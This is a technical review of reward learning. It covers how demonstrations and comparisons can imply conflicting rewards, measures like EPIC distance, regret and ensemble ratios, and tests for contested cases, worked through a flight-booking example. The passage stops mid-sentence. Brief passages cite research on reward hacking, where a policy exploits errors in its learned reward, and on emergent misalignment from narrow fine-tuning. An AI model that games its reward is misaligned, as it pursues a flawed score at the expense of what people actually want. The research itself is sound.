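# Detecting disagreement between feedback sources and abstaining or deferring on contested rewards

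## How demonstrations and comparisons can imply different rewards

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what a person wants from evidence the person supplies, instead of from a goal an engineer has written down. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or course of behaviour a number, which is higher for what the person wants more. Engineers use these methods because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Nobody has a formula for considerate driving, for example, and a capable system can score well on an incomplete formula while doing the wrong thing.

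Much of the evidence comes from demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, such as driving a car, guiding a robot's arm or booking a flight. In a comparison, the person looks at two trajectories, or courses of behaviour, and says which is better. The demonstration reward is estimated only from the demonstrations, and the comparison reward is estimated only from the comparisons.

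Demonstrations and comparisons each have gaps that the other can fill. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that demonstrations do not generally determine a single reward, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Comparisons let people judge the machine's behaviour directly, but Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that each answer gives at most one bit of information. They therefore use demonstrations for a rough overall picture of the reward and comparisons for the details.

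### From choices to rewards

The learner has to infer the reward from demonstrations or comparisons, so it needs a model of how a person with a given reward would behave. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback can be modeled as a person choosing from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. In a comparison, the set is the two options shown to the person, while in a demonstration it is everything the person could have done, which nobody lists.

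For comparisons the pattern gives the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

R(A) is the total reward of trajectory A. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. The person chooses at random when β is 0 and almost never errs when β is large. If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, the person chooses A about 52% of the time when β is 0.1, 73% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 5.

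For demonstrations the common version, the Boltzmann model, applies the same idea to each action in turn and multiplies the results:

P(demonstration) = product over steps of exp(β·Q(s, a)) / [sum over b of exp(β·Q(s, b))]

Here s is the situation, a is the action the person took, and b ranges over all available actions. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) models the person's choices one action at a time because a person in an unpredictable world cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance.

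Each formula is a likelihood: the probability of the observed feedback, supposing a particular reward were the true one. The usual way to use both sources is to multiply their likelihoods together, along with whatever the learner believed beforehand:

P(R given all feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations given R) × P(comparisons given R)

DemPref, the algorithm of Bıyık and colleagues, combines demonstrations and comparisons in sequence. It first uses the demonstrations to sharpen a vague prior over rewards, then multiplies the result by the likelihood of each answer to a comparison question. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order yields at least as much information as asking the questions first, if the Boltzmann model describes the demonstrator. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, found that mixing feedback types often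 helps. But multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the same reward lies behind both sources and both likelihoods describe the person correctly. A false assumption about which rewards are possible or how people give feedback is a misspecification.

### Four flights

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant that must book one of four flights for its owner, Alice. The options are: $1 and 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, and $9 and 1 hour. In the paper, Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but her past bookings favour cheap ones. The version here uses the same numbers but replaces her stated wish with a set of comparison answers, and treats her bookings as demonstrations. The comparisons imply a weight of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, while the demonstrations imply −9 per dollar and −1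 per hour.

| Flight | Comparison reward (−1, −9) | Demonstration reward (−9, −1) | Average of the weights (−5, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 h | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 h | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 h | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 h | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The two rewards rank the flights in opposite orders, so the booking is contested, and the choice depends on which reward the assistant follows. If one flight had been both the cheapest and the shortest, both rewards would have ranked it first, and the difference between them would not have affected this booking.

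Averaging the weights favours the second flight, which neither source ranks first. That flight may be a decent compromise, or it may be one Alice would never choose, if one estimate is right and the other is a mistake. The average also depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Multiplying the demonstration weights by ten doesn't change which flight they favour, but averaging the resulting (−90, −10) with (−1, −9) ranks the first flight highest.

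Multiplying the likelihoods does not solve the assistant's problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that when misspecification makes two sources conflict, every candidate reward makes at least one of them very improbable, and rescaling such tiny numbers into a belief is likely to produce garbage. A calculation that is not from their paper shows this for the flights. Suppose the assistant sees one booking of the first flight and one answer that prefers the fourth flight to the first, with β at 1 for both. The demonstration reward gives the booking a probability of 0.99 and the answer a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. The comparison reward does the reverse. The averaged weights give the booking a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the answer a probability of 0.5. Among these three candidates, the product therefore favours the average by a factor of about 10²¹, which would make the assistant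 almost certain of a reward that neither source supports.

If the learner may consider any weights, the best fit to the observations is that Alice likes paying more and flying longer. Large, equal and positive weights on dollars and hours make the first and fourth flights tie for best, which gives each observation a probability close to one half. If the learner can't use positive weights, the best fit is a person who cares about neither price nor time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would instead have the assistant spread its belief over the plausible trade-offs and check with Alice before booking.

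### Where the disagreement comes from

Sometimes the rewards differ because there is too little data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) formally compares the two kinds of feedback and explains that demonstrations tell a learner only how one trajectory compares with others from the same starting point, whereas comparisons can rank any two trajectories. If each of Alice's past searches happened to offer one flight that was both cheapest and fastest, her bookings would fit a preference for low prices and a preference for speed equally well. If a learner inferred that she preferred low prices, that reward could conflict with her comparison answers even though her bookings and answers were consistent with each other. More bookings, on days when the cheapest flight wasn't the fastest, would resolve the ambiguity.

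The sources can also differ in noise. Steering a robot arm with many joints is difficult, while saying which of two arm movements looks better is easy, so the same person may need a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons. Many systems use one fixed value for both. If Alice's true weights are (−9, −1) and her β is only 0.1, perhaps because the booking site is confusing, she would take the second flight about 37% of the time. A learner that assumes her β is 10 gives that choice a probability of about 2 in 10²² under her true reward, so it must look for another reward to explain the booking. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend fitting β to each kind of feedback.

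A missing feature has a more lasting effect. The flight model includes only price and duration. If Alice chose cheap flights because they left from the airport near her home, the learner would attribute her choices to price. Her comparison answers would not reflect this preference either, because the screen shows only dollars and hours. More bookings like these would increase the learner's confidence in the wrong explanation. Bıyık and colleagues take the list of features as given, as earlier work does, and their method's guarantees depend on that list.

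The model of how people answer can be wrong as well. Bradley-Terry allows only clear preferences, so a person who cannot decide has no way to say so. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) starts from this omission. Alice may find the $2 flight and the $6 flight impossible to rank because price and speed conflict. If she has to pick one anyway, the learner will record a preference she does not have and miss her hesitation, which would have been useful because it shows where her two aims conflict.

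Finally, people may not do what they judge best on reflection. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. Observing her more closely will not settle whether her stated preference or her behavior should count.

There is some evidence that people's own driving differs from the driving they prefer as passengers. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove a simulated route and returned later as passengers to rate four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own, which the researchers had disguised. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the students overall preferred more defensive driving than they had shown.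 On each task, at least 80% favoured the style they believed was closest to their own, but around half misidentified it. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that only some drivers want a car that drives as they do, and that most prefer a passive style.

These studies come close to testing whether demonstrations and comparisons imply different rewards, but they don't test it directly. Basu and colleagues collected ratings of only a few whole driving styles and fitted no reward to either source, so they did not measure a gap between a demonstration reward and a comparison reward. Someone may also consistently prefer brisk driving when they are at the wheel and gentle driving when they are a passenger. In that case, the mistake is using one reward to model both situations.

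The right fix for a disagreement depends on its cause. More data resolves disagreement that comes from thin evidence, and a better estimate of β resolves disagreement that comes from uneven noise. Conflict, in the strict sense, is the disagreement that remains after both corrections. It points to a missing feature, a wrong model of feedback, or a person with conflicting preferences.

### Joint learning with one bad source

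Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, built a learner on the product rule and then damaged its inputs one at a time. MAVRL accepts demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, and stops, in which a supervisor halts the agent. One neural network outputs a mean reward and a variance for each situation and action. A second network estimates the long-run values, Q, that the demonstration and stop formulas need. Training raises the sum of the log-likelihoods of all the feedback, which is equivalent to raising the product of the likelihoods. Two further terms keep the reward near a neutral starting belief and the two networks consistent with each other.

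In MAVRL, the amount of data and the likelihood formulas determine how much a demonstration counts against a comparison, so no engineer has to decide. Baur and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, which trains a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and averages the results, following *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is roughly the best achievable, averaging scored 94.1, 54.9 and 47.3 on three grid worlds (small boards of squares that an agent crosses to reach a goal) and 59.9 on a simulated lunar landing. MAVRL, using all four kinds of feedback, scored 100, 100, 95.3 and 93.5 on the same tasks. Baur and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging rewards that are on different scales because they were trained separately, like Alice's weights before and after the tenfold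 change.

When the formulas set the weights, however, each source's influence depends on its β, so a wrong β gives a source the wrong influence. The corruption experiment shows how much harm that can do. On each grid the learner received 1 demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, all simulated from a known true reward. The researchers then made one source far noisier than the learner assumed. For demonstrations, they generated the data with β at 0.1 while the learner used 10, and for comparisons the two values were 0.01 and 5. For ratings, they added random error, and for stops, they made the simulated supervisor much slower to stop the agent than the learner expected. The scores are averages over 10 runs.

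| Corrupted source | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

Joint learning kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were bad. With a bad demonstration, it kept 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse grid, about as little as when every source was bad, and 77% on the trap grid. Clean comparisons alone scored 59.2, 80.0 and 78.3 on the same three grids, so a learner that used only those would have done better than one that also used the bad demonstration. The standard errors for the corrupted demonstrations run from 9 to 17 points, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but the drops on the cliff and sparse grids are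 far too large to be due to chance.

Baur and colleagues call demonstrations the structural weak point of the method. A likely reason is that each demonstration contributes one factor per step to the product, at a β that treats each step as nearly flawless. Each grid also had only one demonstration, so no second one could contradict it. The experiment does not show how the result would change with ten demonstrations or a lower β.

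The experiment also tests noise rather than conflict. Each simulated person had a single true reward, and the corrupted demonstrations were close to random. In a real conflict, the demonstrations would consistently favour a different reward from the comparisons. That could well be worse, because extra demonstrations dilute random error but repeat a consistent bias, which makes the combined estimate more confident. Baur and colleagues leave real human feedback, with its systematic biases, to later work. Their training procedure adds the demonstration term to the comparison term without checking whether the two point to the same reward.

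## Measuring the gap between two learned rewards with distances and ensembles

Comparing the numbers in two rewards does not reliably show whether the rewards conflict, because many different sets of numbers produce the same behaviour. Multiplying Alice's demonstration weights by ten leaves the choice of flights unchanged but moves the weights a straight-line distance of 81.5. Her comparison weights rank the flights in the opposite order, yet they are only 11.3 away from the original demonstration weights.

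Rescaling is one change that leaves behaviour alone. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step is another, at least in tasks that run on indefinitely. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, also allow for potential shaping, which adds a bonus for moving into some situations and an equal charge for leaving them:

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

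Here s is the state before action a, and s' is the state after it. The potential Φ gives each state a number, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a trajectory, the amounts added and subtracted at neighbouring steps cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which no action can change, and a final term that shrinks as the trajectory gets longer.

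Suppose a reward gives 0 for flying from home to a hub, 10 for flying on to the destination, and 8 for a direct flight. Potential shaping with a potential of 4 at the hub and 0 at the other two places, without discounting, changes the rewards for the two legs to 4 and 6. They still add up to 10, and the direct flight still earns 8. A leg-by-leg comparison would show a large difference between the original and shaped rewards, although both favour the connecting route by 2.

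Demonstrations and comparisons can easily produce rewards that differ in these harmless ways. In the Bradley-Terry formula, only the product of β and R affects the probabilities, so a learner that assumes twice the true β will learn rewards half as large.

### EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues built a distance that ignores all these changes and called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has two stages. The first removes the shaping by putting each reward into a standard form:

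C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and E is the average over those draws. If shaping has raised the potential of s, every step out of s has a lower reward. The average reward for leaving s falls by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s' likewise cancels the effect of the potential of s', the situation after the step, and the last term removes any constant.

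The second stage evaluates both standardised rewards on a collection of steps, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and computes their correlation ρ. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying Alice's demonstration weights by ten doesn't change the distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a measure of this kind is a pseudometric, which, unlike an ordinary distance, can be zero for two functions with different values, as a comparison of rewards requires.

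Booking a flight is a single step, so there is no shaping to remove and the distance depends only on the correlation. Over the four flights, Alice's two rewards have a correlation of −0.87, which gives a distance of 0.97, close to the maximum.

That figure depends heavily on which flights are in the list. Suppose the list also included a flight that costs $20 and takes 20 hours. It scores −200 under both rewards, far below every other flight, and this agreement dominates the correlation, which rises to 0.78, while the distance drops to 0.33. Alice's booking is unaffected, because the new flight isn't the top option under either reward and the two still disagree completely about the other four. A low EPIC distance can therefore reflect only agreement about which options are terrible.

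Coverage can also hide a difference by leaving out the steps where the two rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to show this, in a maze where a simulated point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An agent that moves at random seldom reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal reaches it even less often. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was about 0.00005 under expert coverage, but 0.397 under a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Demonstrations provide expert coverage, so a learner that compares its two rewards only on the demonstrated steps could miss a serious conflict elsewhere.

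Broader coverage also has a drawback. The first stage of EPIC draws the situations before and after a step independently, which produces steps that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Two networks may agree about driving but disagree sharply about an impossible step, such as a car jumping between cities. Gleave and colleagues recommend coverage that is broad but plausible, and found EPIC fairly stable across the ordinary choices of coverage they tried.

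### The loss from following the other reward

A more direct measure looks at behaviour. Find the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) under the demonstration reward, and score it with the comparison reward. The loss, or regret, is how far it falls short of the best achievable score:

regret = G_C(best policy for C) − G_C(best policy for D)

C is the comparison reward, D is the demonstration reward, and G_C is the expected total reward under C. Swapping C and D gives the loss under the demonstration reward, which can be quite different.

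The demonstration reward ranks the $1 flight highest of the original four. The comparison reward gives that flight −82 and its own top-ranked flight −18, so the regret is 64, the full range from best to worst. The regret in the other direction, measured by the demonstration reward, is also 64. Adding the $20 flight changes neither figure. However, regret depends on scale. Multiplying the demonstration weights by ten raises the regret measured by that reward from 64 to 640. Dividing by the range from best to worst removes the effect of scale but makes the result depend on the list of flights again, because the terrible flight widens the range to 182 and lowers the result from 1 to 0.35.

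Regret is the natural measure for deciding whether a case is contested, but it covers only the situations where someone computes it. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner ranks A first, C second and B third. The learner goes to A, so the regret is zero. If A becomes unavailable, the learner goes to C, the worst option.

Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a three-by-three grid, where one reward marks out a path and the other puts a cliff beside it. When every move works as intended, the same route is optimal under both rewards, so the regret is zero. When the agent can slip, a longer and safer route is optimal under the cliff reward, and the regret is above zero. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 in both cases.

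The best policy is also hard to find in complicated tasks, so training may fail even when the reward is good. The resulting regret will look like a disagreement between the rewards. EPIC needs no policy training, and a low-precision estimate took 17 seconds on a simple task.

A theorem by Gleave and colleagues connects the two measures:

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_C‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R_C‖ is the overall size of the comparison reward. K is the largest factor by which either best policy makes a step more common than it is in the coverage distribution. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret, even in an untested environment, provided the coverage distribution includes the steps the policies take there. Zero regret does not imply a small distance, because if the environment moves at random whatever the agent does, all policies score the same and regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

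The guarantee is also weak in practice. A calculation that is not in the paper shows that regret cannot exceed 2√K · ‖R_C‖ / (1 − γ) for any two rewards. K is at least 1, so once the EPIC distance reaches 0.125, the theorem's bound is no tighter than this limit. Small distances can be reassuring, but above that level the regret itself has to be computed.

### Large gaps without conflict

The maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues give a reason for caution about treating distance between learned rewards as a sign of conflict. The researchers simulated comparisons and demonstrations from the same true reward, then trained one reward on the comparisons and two on the demonstrations. For the demonstrations they used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to separate the expert's steps from those of a policy learning to imitate the expert. One of the two demonstration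 rewards could depend only on the situation, while the other could also depend on the action. The researchers then trained new policies on each learned reward and scored them with the true one.

| Reward | Distance to true reward, random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage | Return in training maze | Return in new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
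| From comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| From demonstrations, situation only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, situation and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Gleave and colleagues measured every reward against the true one but did not compare the learned rewards with each other. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, the published distances put bounds on the distance between any two learned rewards. Under random coverage, the reward learned from comparisons must be between about 0.50 and 0.64 from the reward learned from demonstrations using situations only. For the demonstration reward that also uses actions, the range is about 0.71 to 0.84.

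These distances are large even though the simulated person had no conflict. The demonstration method failed to recover a reward that works away from the expert's path. The policies learned alongside those rewards did reasonably well, scoring −5.43 and −5.05 in the training maze, so the method learned the behaviour without learning a usable reward. A system that treated every large EPIC distance as conflict would have raised a false alarm here.

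A small mistake about how a person chooses can have an equally large effect when the data contain little variation. Suppose Alice values a dollar saved and an hour saved at one unit each, with β = 1. In one search, the cheaper flight saves her $2 but takes 2 hours longer, so she picks it half the time. In another, it saves $2.20 for the same 2 extra hours, so she should pick it about 55% of the time. But the site lists the faster flight first in the second search, and Alice's slight habit of taking the first result lowers the figure to 45%. A learner that doesn't model this habit can fit the data only with values of about −1 for both dollars and hours saved. These values imply that Alice prefers to spend more money and more time on flights, and the learned reward is at the maximum EPIC distance from her true one.

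A shift of ten percentage points in one kind of search causes the reversal. It has such a large effect because the two searches are almost identical, so the small difference between them has to determine both values. If the cheaper flight saved $4 in the second search, the same shift would shrink both values by a little over a third and leave the balance between them correct. Alice's comparison answers would not contain the habit, because the screen would list the flights in random order. The two rewards would be far apart even though her wishes never changed, and booking more flights of the same kind would not bring them together.

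### Dividing the gap by the spread

EPIC and regret do not separate conflict from thin data, and EPIC gives one number for a whole reward function when a system usually has to choose between particular options. Ensembles help with both problems. Train several models on the comparisons alone and several on the demonstrations alone, giving each member a different random resample of its source's data. For a given pair of options, each member produces a margin, which is its reward for one option minus its reward for the other. Each ensemble then has a mean margin m and a spread s, the standard deviation of its members' margins. The gap between the sources, measured against the spread within them, is

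ratio = |m_C − m_D| / √(s_C² + s_D²)

Suppose Alice has answered 35 questions comparing a fast flight with a cheap one, and chose the fast one 27 times. She has also made 47 bookings when both were on offer, and took the fast flight 18 times. With β at 1, the margin is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the fast flight, which is 1.2 for the comparisons and −0.5 for the bookings. Resampling these records would give spreads of about 0.4 and 0.3. The gap is 1.7 and the combined spread is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, so the ratio is 3.4. If both spreads were accurate and the errors followed a bell curve, a ratio that large would occur by chance about once in 1,500 cases. With a quarter as much data in the same proportions, the spreads would double and the ratio would fall to 1.7, which is only weak evidence that the two rewards differ.

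The spread in this formula is the standard deviation across the ensemble members. The formula doesn't divide it by the square root of their number, as is usual, because training a hundred members instead of five gives a steadier average but adds no data beyond Alice's answers to 35 questions.

How the ensemble members differ also matters. Members trained on the same data from different starting points show only how unstable the training is, which is one part of the uncertainty. That part can be large. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that reward models trained independently on the same preference dataset can disagree substantially, and they propose accounting for this variance when training a policy. Their result concerns one source of feedback and does not test conflict between two. But it means that a single comparison model and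 a single demonstration model would probably disagree in places even if the person had been perfectly consistent, so a system with only one of each has no baseline for judging the gap between them.

The two margins must also be on a common scale. In the example, both are log-odds with the same β. For two neural networks, one option is to divide each ensemble's rewards by their standard deviation over a shared set of reference trajectories, although the choice of that set brings back the coverage problem. Multiplying a margin by a positive constant does not change its sign. In the example the signs differ, so the sources recommend different flights at any scale.

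A case can have a high ratio without being contested. If the margins were 1.2 and 0.5 with spreads of 0.1 each, the ratio would be about 5, but both sources would still favour the fast flight. Opposite signs are also weak evidence that a case is contested when one margin is uncertain. The bookings' margin of −0.5 is 1.7 spreads below zero, so it is less certain that Alice's bookings favour the cheap flight than that her two records differ.

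### What pooling the data hides

Training a single ensemble on all the data and checking where its members disagree can miss the conflict entirely, because every member is trained on both records and learns roughly the same compromise. Pooling Alice's answers and bookings gives 45 choices of the fast flight out of 82, for a margin of 0.2 and a spread of about 0.22. That spread is smaller than the spread of either source alone.

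We would expect the same result from a person who hardly cares which flight she takes. Doubling both records in the same proportions makes the problem worse. The pooled spread shrinks to about 0.16, which makes the compromise look more certain, while the ratio between the separate ensembles rises to about 4.8. The same limit applies to any method that uses the spread of a pooled ensemble, including methods that use it to choose questions.

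Weighting each source by its certainty does not reveal the conflict between them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tried a rule that divides each source's estimate by its spread, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the inverse spreads. For Alice this gives (1.2/0.4 − 0.5/0.3) / (1/0.4 + 1/0.3), or about 0.23, compared with 0.35 for a plain average. Neither number shows that one source clearly favors the fast flight and the other leans the opposite way, so a system that combines its estimates should also keep the separate ones.

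### Separate reward models for six kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* comes closest to a large test of separate reward models for different feedback sources. The study simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. It trained a reward model on each kind in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving. It used five datasets to allow for chance, each with 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the two kinds that use groups. Each model was a small ensemble of four partly overlapping networks.

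On the robot locomotion tasks, most kinds of feedback produced rewards that correlated highly with the true one on data held back from training, but demonstrations and corrections did not. All the feedback was based on the same true reward. Ratings and comparisons were derived directly from it, whereas demonstrations and corrections came from expert agents trained on it. Those agents were imperfect. On the Walker2d task, the average scores of the four agents that were kept ranged from about 3,700 to 5,900.

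The training method probably added to the difference. It turned each demonstration into a comparison by pairing the expert's segment with random behaviour and training the model to prefer the expert's. A model can learn to tell skilled movement from random movement without learning to rank two moderately good attempts, which are the kind of pairs in the comparison data. The low correlation is therefore evidence about the expert and the training method as much as about the reward.

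A reward's correlation with the true reward was also only weakly related overall to the score of an agent trained on it. On the Humanoid task, agents came close to the expert's performance with rewards that correlated poorly with the true one, especially when those rewards were learned from demonstrations. On the Ant task, a reward with a high correlation led to mediocre performance. Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC distance did predict returns in their maze. The two results are not directly comparable, because plain correlation, unlike EPIC, does not remove shaping, but together they make it unwise to rely on correlation without also checking regret.

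Averaging the six models gave mixed results, even though the researchers first standardized each model's output with a running mean and standard deviation. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the average matched the best single type of feedback. On Walker2d, it did no better than the typical single type, and sometimes did worse. In earlier trials on a version of HalfCheetah, every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections outperformed both of its members. Corrections performed worst alone and made combinations worse. In later tests by Baur and colleagues, averaging also performed worse than joint learning.

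In these tests, the combined sources share one true reward. Averaging does well if the models make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. When the sources really conflict, the difference between the models is information about the person, and averaging would cancel that too.

### Errors that every member shares

The ratio is only as reliable as the spreads in its denominator. Each member's margin is the sum of the true margin, an error shared by all members of its ensemble, and an error of its own. The spread reflects only the members' individual errors. If Alice's bookings contain her habit of taking the first result, resampled bookings contain it too. Every member then learns the habit, so the spread is small even though the margins are wrong.

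The usual case for ensembles assumes that their members make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why combining several reward models reduces reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting errors in its learned reward. It also finds that the influence of those errors grows exponentially as developers loosen the penalty that keeps the policy close to its original behaviour. But combining models cannot remove a mistake they all make, and a looser penalty makes it easier for the policy to reach that mistake.

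For two sources, the gap between the means contains any real conflict plus the difference between the two shared errors. With more data, the spreads shrink but the shared errors remain, so even a trivial flaw in one method will eventually produce a huge ratio. The maze results above show how far apart two methods can end up without any real conflict. A ratio of 3.4 is good evidence that the two procedures would settle on different margins for this pair of flights, but the difference could come from Alice or from the procedures.

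Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different techniques or from different data, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be right. This is sensible when the techniques are truly different, but ten models built on the same comparisons, or on the same incomplete list of features, should not count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

Spreads can also be too small. A calibrated spread matches the size of the errors it is supposed to describe. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested a rule that weighted each source by its certainty, and names poor calibration of the uncertainties as a possible cause of the rule's limitations.

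The spreads can be checked without knowing the true reward by splitting the comparisons at random into two halves, training an ensemble on each, and computing the same ratio between the two ensembles for many pairs of options. Both halves come from the same person answering the same kind of question, so there is no real conflict between them. The ratio should therefore exceed 2 in about 5% of cases if the spreads are accurate and the errors follow a bell curve. If it exceeds 2 in 20% of cases, the spreads are too small by a factor of about 1.6. If the spreads from the demonstrations are too small by the same factor, Alice's ratio of 3.4 should be about 2.2. The check can't detect errors that both halves share.

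### Language models

Language models seem a natural place to look for this kind of conflict because developers often train them on both sources. They first fine-tune a model to imitate answers that people have written (demonstrations), then train a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. If the fine-tuned model assigns a much higher probability to one answer and the reward model scores another much higher, that might indicate that the demonstrations and the choices reflect different wishes. A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that makes this comparison and treats the disagreement as a signal.

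*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour much more widely. The researchers fine-tuned two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and reward models built from them on the same 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance. They then tested the models on 799 pairs from a range of domains. A different AI system from the one behind the training pairs wrote these, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising the first system's style. For the language models they compared the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the two answers, and for the reward models they compared the two scores. The effect was much weaker in all the language models than in the reward models.

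Both kinds of model learned from the same pairs, so this does not test demonstrations against comparisons. It suggests that a policy and a reward model can rank answers differently because of how they were built and scored, even when trained on identical data. A gap between an imitation-trained policy and a comparison-trained reward model would need to be larger than that difference to be evidence of what people want.

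The choice of score for the policy also matters, because a language model gives high probability to common phrases whether or not anyone would prefer them. One remedy is to score an answer by how much fine-tuning raised its log-probability. Suppose fine-tuning raises one answer's log-probability from −46 to −40 and another's from −33 to −30. The second answer is still more probable by 10 units, but the first rose by 3 units more. If the reward model also preferred the first answer, it would conflict with the raw log-probabilities but agree with the changes.

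Treating that change in log-probability as a reward can be justified when training maximises a reward R minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the original model. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/λ) and rescales, so R equals λ times the change in log-probability, plus a constant for each prompt that cancels in the margin between two answers. Fine-tuning on example answers raises the probability of whatever the writers wrote, including their habits of length and tone, rather than directly maximising this objective. The resulting margin is therefore at best a rough estimate of the demonstration reward.

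## Testing whether one reward can explain both kinds of feedback

If Alice's bookings and her comparison answers reflect the same preferences, a reward learned from the bookings should help predict the answers. Testing this directly requires no ensemble or artificial set of steps, because it uses only choices Alice actually made.

### Scoring a reward on the other source

The test has five steps:

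1. Train a reward on the demonstrations alone.
2. Divide the comparisons at random into a training set and a test set. Keep the demonstration reward fixed, and use the training set to fit a single scale factor b, which takes the place of β in the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Take the natural logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to each answer in the test set, and average the results. This is the held-out likelihood, in logarithms per comparison.
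4. Train a comparison reward on the training set and score it on the same test answers.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction, with a reward trained on comparisons and scored on unseen demonstrations.

Because the learner fits b to the answers, a difference in noise alone should not lower the score much.

A coin flip gives every answer a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. Suppose the comparison reward scores −0.45, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.64 for the answer Alice gave. If the demonstration reward also scores about −0.45, her bookings predict her answers as well as her other answers do. If it scores −0.69, her bookings don't help predict her answers. The comparison reward's score is needed as a benchmark because if it were also −0.69, Alice's answers would be close to random, or the model too poor to predict them, and the test would not show whether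 her bookings and answers conflict.

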